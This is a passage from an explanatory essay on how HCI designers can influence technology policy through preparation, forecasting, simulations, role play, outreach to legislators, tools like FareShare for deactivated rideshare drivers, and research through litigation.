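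Parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. A waiting period hurts whichever company is ahead the most and gives others time to catch up. A government with the power to block training could also use it against Anthropic. Congress could also protect newcomers by copying the $500 million revenue test from the state laws. The danger of capture is more serious in the details, because somebody has to decide which tests a model must pass and when a model counts as "much stronger". If most of the people qualified to make those decisions work for the leading developers, those companies could heavily influence the rules even under a law they didn't write.

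## Ways for designers to time their work

Designers outside the leading companies can also influence technical details, such as which tests an AI model must pass, but only if they have something to offer when officials are deciding. Yang and colleagues advise them to prepare long before a policy window opens, help create public demand for a policy, and respond quickly once the window opens. Where the law has a gap, they suggest building systems that protect people until the law does.

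### Where the advice comes from

Yang and colleagues first searched HCI papers and books for accounts of designers working with policymakers, and found very few. Many papers describe workshops in which affected people helped draft policy recommendations, but it is hard to tell whether any government acted on them. Even the most successful collaborations left little record of how the two sides worked together.

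To learn more, the seven authors held a workshop in 2023 at CHI, a leading HCI conference. It brought together 57 researchers and practitioners from the Americas, Asia, Australia and Europe, and published more than 60 papers about their projects, which ranged from tenant protection to the surveillance of migrant workers. The authors then spent a year discussing what they had collected.

This was a good way to gather ideas but not to test them. The participants had chosen to come and were describing their own work, and nobody compared teams that followed the advice with teams that didn't. Yang and colleagues leave the question of whether their strategies work to later research. They couldn't agree on whether their main proposal, to treat policy as a central part of HCI, was too radical or too obvious. They all worked in the United States or Europe, and all but one of the workshop's authors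 were based in democracies, so the advice may not suit countries where officials rarely ask the public for comments.

### Preparing before a window opens

Preparation includes routine work, such as answering agencies' requests for comment, writing newspaper articles and getting to know officials before they need anything. The quiet years are also a good time for slow research. US data breach laws differ by state, for instance, so researchers can compare how similar people fare under different rules.

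How closely designers need to work with policymakers depends on the technology. Yang and colleagues think that a thoughtful note on policy at the end of a study can help a lot on a subject like accessibility. They expect social networks, gig-work platforms and large AI models to need continuing partnerships with policymakers, because a few companies hold the information that researchers need and may release it only if the law requires them to.

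Designers also have to learn what officials accept as evidence. An HCI study usually looks closely at one group using one system, while a law may cover millions of people and many products. In the invented case of the location setting, interviews with 30 stalking victims could show how abusers use location data, but not how many people they harm. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend stating how widely a finding applies, and whether it calls for a new law, different wording or better enforcement.

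Medicine has clearer expectations about evidence than technology policy does. In the workshop proposal, *Designing Technology and Policy Simultaneously*, Yang, Wong and colleagues (2023) point out that the US Food and Drug Administration sets out the evidence a new drug needs and the order in which to gather it, from animal studies to randomised trials. They ask whether technology policy could have something similar. If it did, a designer could start collecting the right evidence years before a bill existed.

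Designers can also prepare a good comparison, because legislators often understand a new technology through an older one. Suppose the police attach a GPS tracker to a car. If this is like following the car on public roads, they don't need a warrant, but if it is like trespassing on private property, they do. The US Supreme Court considered such a case in 2012, and the majority treated the tracker as a physical intrusion on the owner's property. Interest groups compete to supply these comparisons, and designers who know how a system works can offer a more accurate one before a misleading one becomes established.

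Designers can send this material to state AI committees. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 US states had set up a committee to study AI and that 18 of these had published a report. The committees often report once a year, so researchers can plan around them. The legislatures they advise are also increasingly active. States had enacted one AI law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024.

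The researchers coded the benefits and risks in all 18 reports, then compared the risks with the AI Risk Repository, a classification drawn from HCI and related research. The reports called for balanced, responsible use of AI but gave more attention to its benefits than to its risks. Their discussion of risks was brief and vague, and covered only some of the risks in the research.

The main gap in the committees' work was what HCI researchers call the socio-technical side of AI, meaning that a system's effects depend on the people, places and organisations around it as well as on the software. The committees tended to treat each risk in isolation. Migineishvili and colleagues give the example of AI tools for managing forests and wildfires, which may help people who oversee a large area but offer little to field workers who already know the ground. A committee that asked only whether the tool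 was accurate would miss this difference. Designers could help by giving committees studies of who uses a system, who benefits and who has to deal with its mistakes.

A published report doesn't record everything that committee members discussed, and a short document about AI across the whole economy has to leave things out. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the research literature is not a neutral standard either. The comparison shows where designers have something to add, but it doesn't show that their contributions would help legislators make better laws.

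### Forecasts, simulations and role play

Designers often explore the future through speculative design, which uses imaginary products and stories to provoke discussion about what might go wrong. Officials also want to know how likely each harm is and how soon it might come. An unlikely catastrophe, such as nuclear war, calls for a different policy than a harm that develops slowly but surely, such as climate change.

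Emily Dardaman and Abhishek Gupta brought a method to the 2023 workshop that puts numbers on such predictions. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method has three steps:

1. Write a question about a future capability, with clear criteria for deciding the answer.
2. Ask many people with different expertise for a numerical prediction, along with their methods, assumptions and uncertainty.
3. Combine the predictions and check how far they agree. Some organisers also have the forecasters challenge each other's assumptions and revise their answers.

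A design team could ask five forecasters how likely it is that, by the end of 2028, a phone app will be able to identify strangers from a photograph at least 95 per cent of the time on a named public test. If they answer 30, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent, the median is 60 per cent. If the team had planned to start work on a protective design in 2029, it might decide to start now.

Explicit probabilities also let us check who forecasts well. A common measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the app appears and 0.36 if it doesn't. A lower average over many questions is better. Nobody can score a story about a sinister app this way, but the story may raise a danger the forecasters never thought to ask about.

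Forecasters can use the method to predict capabilities much more easily than harms or political attention. They can say when an app will probably recognise faces, but not when a stalker will use it in a case that reaches the newspapers. Yang and colleagues offer the method as a provocation to HCI researchers and give no evidence that it has helped anyone time a policy.

When several organisations control parts of the same problem, a simulation can help them prepare together. In 2023 Hauke Sandhaus, Wendy Ju and Qian Yang proposed iCAPS, a platform for designing self-driving cars, streets and rules at the same time, using a detailed computer model of a city called a "digital twin". Suppose too many pedestrians are being hit near a school. The carmaker could program its cars to give way earlier, the city could move the place where parents stop, or legislators could lower the speed limit. Testing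 all three changes in the model could show whether they work well together and how they affect traffic and pollution elsewhere.

This matters because a failed public policy can do damage that is hard to reverse, whereas designers are used to learning from failures. But a simulation replaces real people with assumptions about how they behave. If the simulated children always use the crossing, the street will look safer than it is. Whoever runs the simulation also has to decide which goals to measure and whom to invite. Yang and colleagues doubt that designers could bring every relevant policymaker together, and ask which laws designers should then prioritize.

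Role play needs much less equipment. *Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation* (Yu, Hoggenmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of about two hours on self-driving vehicles, with 12 HCI researchers in two groups. Each group drew cards, wrote a story about a person and a vehicle, and chose something that could go wrong. Some members then proposed a design to fix the problem while others, playing policymakers, proposed a rule. Next, each side tried to undermine the other's proposal. The designers looked for harmful products that would obey the rule, and the policymakers drafted rules that would spoil the design. Finally, both sides revised their proposals.

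One group invented Joey, a corrupt police officer who delayed his self-driving patrol car's software updates to hide his misconduct. The policymakers proposed allowing only vetted officers who had passed a test to operate such cars. The designers responded with a hand scanner that confirmed the officer's identity. This met the rule but would have let Joey in every day, because the scanner didn't check his behavior. The policymakers then considered vetting officers repeatedly. The designers also planned patrol cars that checked one another over a network. The policymakers attacked this plan by requiring a stable connection at all times, which would have kept the cars out of rural areas with poor coverage.

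The exercise shows that people can find loopholes in a draft rule with little effort, before anyone has built the product that would exploit them. California's AB 370 had an obvious loophole, since a website could comply by stating that it ignored Do Not Track, though legislators may have knowingly accepted this. But all 12 participants were HCI researchers, including those who played policymakers. Real officials would have known about budgets, existing law and votes, and might have rejected some proposals at once. The workshop also had only two groups and no comparison, so it can't show that the cards and stories work better than an ordinary discussion.

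### Getting attention for a problem

Yang and colleagues argue that designers could use provocative designs and workshops with the public to create a "groundswell" of opinion that makes politicians act, rather than wait for a pandemic to open a policy window.

There is little evidence that this works for AI. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation on US policy, found that experts mostly set the agenda, and that the public did not appear to play a key role in drawing attention to AI's social and ethical implications. Public anger later helped bring about the European ban on nudification, but people were angry about images of real people generated with Grok.

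There is better evidence for approaching legislators directly. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Each message contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, only background on the think tank, and its theme was either economic and international competition or ethics. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

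The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on a link to more information, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI for legislators. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28 per cent higher for expert information and 34 per cent higher for stories, and the researchers concluded that the two worked equally well. In a later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) put the figure for stories at 30 per cent, which doesn't change the conclusion. Legislators also responded as much to ethics as to economics, whatever their party.

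These are relative increases, so they may represent few extra responses. If 50 of every 1,000 offices in the control group had responded, the increases would mean 64 responses to expert information and 67 to stories. A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. Still, the random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a successful campaigner's recollections, and the emails cost little to send. A designer with a user study could reasonably start the message with one participant's experience, if it was typical, and put the numbers below it.

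In the experiment, offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond, which supports making contact early. But legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded much more than those that meet for only a month or so a year, so the legislators who most need outside help may be the hardest to reach by email. The experiment ran a year before ChatGPT's release, and an email about AI probably has more competition now.

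### Responding within weeks

Once a policy window opens, designers seldom have time for new research. Yang and colleagues advise them to reuse earlier findings, literature reviews and proposals, and to add a "hook" that connects this work to current events.

The form a designer's advice takes depends on who is deciding. When an agency has published a draft rule, a designer can submit a public comment, which becomes part of the record the agency has to consider. The most useful comments identify the clause at issue, report what happened when people used a design that followed it, and suggest different wording. A legislator's staff may prefer a one- or two-page memo. In the invented stalking case, the memo could explain how the abuser found the victim, report what five years of testing had shown about the location setting, and offer a sentence for the bill. A newspaper article can make the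 same case to voters.

Some organisations prepare for policy windows in advance. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration's Rapid Response Network wrote fact sheets and policy briefs in response to requests from congressional offices, and also sent them to about 3,000 state legislators, according to COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* The team that tested California's opt-out icon in two weeks had also prepared, on a smaller scale.

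Universities often reward the opposite of this. For *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers who study threats to people's security and privacy. They said that policy work takes time and rarely earns credit, and that the graduate students who lead many studies usually leave after publication. The person who knows a finding best may therefore leave just as it is ready. Several researchers wanted to influence policy but had little training in it. Some had responded to federal requests for comment, which they thought could lead to invitations to get more involved.

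Yang and colleagues want HCI conferences to publish short papers based on responses to agencies, as well as reviews that turn many earlier findings into a policy proposal. They also suggest that researchers write comments together, which would divide the work among them. This could help younger researchers, who can less easily go months without a publication. But a conference paper would appear after the comment period closed, so it would reward researchers for responding quickly but wouldn't make it easier to do so. Universities would also have to count such papers when they hire and promote people.

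Large companies are better prepared for policy windows than even well-organised researchers. *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) uses Kingdon's model to argue that ChatGPT's release increased the political power of the largest technology companies. A poster by Khanal and colleagues explains how these companies are active in all three of Kingdon's streams. They fund academic research and advertise in the news media, which affects which problems people hear about. They own the infrastructure that makes some solutions look cheap and feasible, and they pay lobbyists and hire former officials. According to DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics*, the researchers also expect generative AI to help companies spot new policy issues and define them first.

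*The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) extends the argument to other stages and areas of policy. It presents the "super policy entrepreneur" as an ideal type, a simplified model against which to compare real companies. The model describes what companies can do, not how often they win. The European nudification ban went ahead even though it restricted xAI, and California's browser law passed a year after advertisers celebrated the veto of its predecessor. Taeihagh acknowledges in a National University of Singapore feature, *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, that public backlash can still stop large companies.

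Designers may be able to match these companies on a narrow question, though not on every subject. The study that found fault with California's red toggle needed very little money for participants. Questions about what happens inside a company's system are much harder to study because only the company has the data. For those questions, designers may do more good by asking for a legal right to access the data than by submitting a study based on guesswork.

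Speed can also exclude the people a policy affects. Taeihagh complains that debates about technology leave decisions to a few technical experts, and a two-week comment period makes that more likely. Researchers interviewed by Usman and colleagues said that earning a community's trust often meant attending events and helping out for a long time with no promise of a publication. There isn't enough time to do that between a scandal and a vote. Working through a community organisation is quicker, but some researchers felt that these organisations expected particular results.

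Designers should ideally consult people before the policy window opens. Yang and colleagues suggest reusing proposals that participants have already tested in workshops. This brings affected people's views into a fast debate, but the participants may have discussed a different design from the one in the bill. A designer should at least say when the workshop took place and what participants saw, and ask some of them about the bill if there is time.

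### Protecting people where the law has a gap

A designer can also build something useful without waiting for officials or a new law. Usman and colleagues give the example of IoT Inspector, a free tool from New York University that lets people check what their smart home devices are doing. At Cornell Tech, the Clinic to End Tech Abuse combines research with direct help for people whose partners use technology to abuse them. Researchers can also learn from both which problems keep coming back.

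Such projects are difficult to keep going. Researchers told Usman and colleagues that they struggled with software updates, users' different devices and a lack of technical staff, and a university tool has no marketing budget. A protection that depends on a grant may disappear when the grant ends. A law can make a good design last longer. According to Yang and colleagues, HCI work on web accessibility informed both US standards and companies' own rules, which then spread accessible designs and made them more durable.

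Sometimes a new law is the wrong goal. Yang and colleagues note that laws have biases and usually make small changes within existing institutions. People who want a larger change may achieve more through community organising, and designers can build tools to help them resist an unjust policy. A designer should ask what a law would add before spending years on one. A meeting with the product team may be enough if a company is willing to fix a confusing screen, but users will probably need a rule if the company makes money from the confusion.

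### Putting a law into practice

Designers can still do useful work after a law passes, when the people it protects have to use it. In *FareShare*, Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) worked with the largest union of rideshare drivers in Washington State. Uber and Lyft can "deactivate" drivers, locking them out of the app and therefore out of work. A 2020 Seattle ordinance gave drivers a right to appeal and to recover lost pay, and a 2022 state law extended these protections across Washington.

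The state law requires back pay under "an agreed-upon formula". Seattle's earlier rules based the calculation on the driver's average daily earnings in the 12 weeks, or 84 days, before the deactivation:

lost pay = (earnings in those 12 weeks ÷ 84) × days locked out

A driver who had earned $12,600 in that time averaged $150 a day, so compensation for a wrongful 40-day deactivation would be $6,000 plus interest. The arithmetic is easy, but the union had trouble getting the earnings data. Staff photographed weeks of statements on the driver's phone, and the legal team typed the figures into a spreadsheet. If staff missed a week, the driver had to come back. Some drivers couldn't open the app at all.

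The researchers spent six months learning how the union handled appeals, then built FareShare to do part of that work. A driver logs in to Uber or Lyft through the tool and agrees to share their data, and an outside company's software collects the trip records. A lawyer enters the date the driver's account was deactivated and gets a report to use in arbitration.

| Task | By hand | With FareShare |
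|---|---|---|
| Collecting a driver's earnings | 20 to 25 minutes | 2 to 3 minutes, then a wait of 2 to 24 hours for the data |
| Calculating lost pay and writing the report | 2 to 3 hours | About 2 minutes |

Rao and colleagues estimate that the tool could save more than 95 per cent of the working time. The union saved less because its lawyers wanted several sources of evidence and staff kept collecting screenshots. If the screenshots took as long as before, the saving was at best about 85 per cent. Almost all of the time saved was the lawyers', while the staff who met drivers had an extra step to complete. These staff kept using the tool partly because drivers made fewer repeat visits.

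In the three months to 31 March 2025, 122 users connected 178 accounts. Data arrived from 143 accounts, and the other 35 (20 per cent) failed. Most of the failures involved Uber accounts and came from the outside company's software, so neither the researchers nor the union could fix them. Uber also sent some drivers a security warning about a login from the wrong city, which made them afraid of losing access again. The university's consent form also caused trouble, because drivers who missed a button had not agreed to share their data with the union. Organisers wanted sharing to be the default, which would have been quicker, but drivers who had just lost their income might not have felt free to object.

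The lawyers found unplanned uses for the data. In one case, they used a trip's coordinates to challenge the company's decision to exclude the trip. But the study didn't measure whether FareShare got drivers more money or got them back to work sooner. The union had helped more than 1,400 drivers regain access and recover about $3.5 million before the trial began, so those results came from the law and the union's staff.

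The researchers could build FareShare because the rule specified a 12-week average, so they knew which data to collect and what to do with it. If the rule had only required "fair compensation", they would have had to guess what to calculate. They also ask whether designers could have helped more by taking part when officials wrote the rules. A designer who had watched staff photograph drivers' phones might have proposed that platforms give the union the earnings records directly. The trial started more than three years after Seattle's ordinance took effect, and much of the tool's work was recovering information the platforms already had.

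### Research through litigation

Kirkham, the computer scientist who brought cases to courts and tribunals, calls this method "research through litigation". It starts from the idea that nobody can learn how a law works just by reading it, because a good law may fail when institutions lack the capacity to apply it.

Yang and colleagues explain that Kirkham chooses cases that will test a particular point of law, argues them, and studies the resulting documents and the experience of taking part. They compare this to a technology probe, a simple device that researchers put in people's homes to see how they respond. A lawsuit similarly shows how companies, officials and judges behave when someone relies on a right. Kirkham reported "serious (and somewhat surreal) concerns" about how the justice system operates.

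Few designers could copy this method. A case can take years and cost a lot, and the court decides when it ends. The researcher is also a party who wants to win, which may affect what they notice and how they interpret it. One person's cases may be a poor guide to how other claimants fare, especially those who know less about the law. Other people are also waiting for the court's time, so a researcher should bring a case only if they have a genuine claim.

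Yang and colleagues ask whether HCI researchers could simulate a court instead. Researchers could use a mock hearing to test in an afternoon whether lawyers agree on what "symmetry in choice" requires of a cookie banner, while the drafters can still change the rule's wording. Unlike a real court, a mock hearing could not make a company hand over its internal correspondence.
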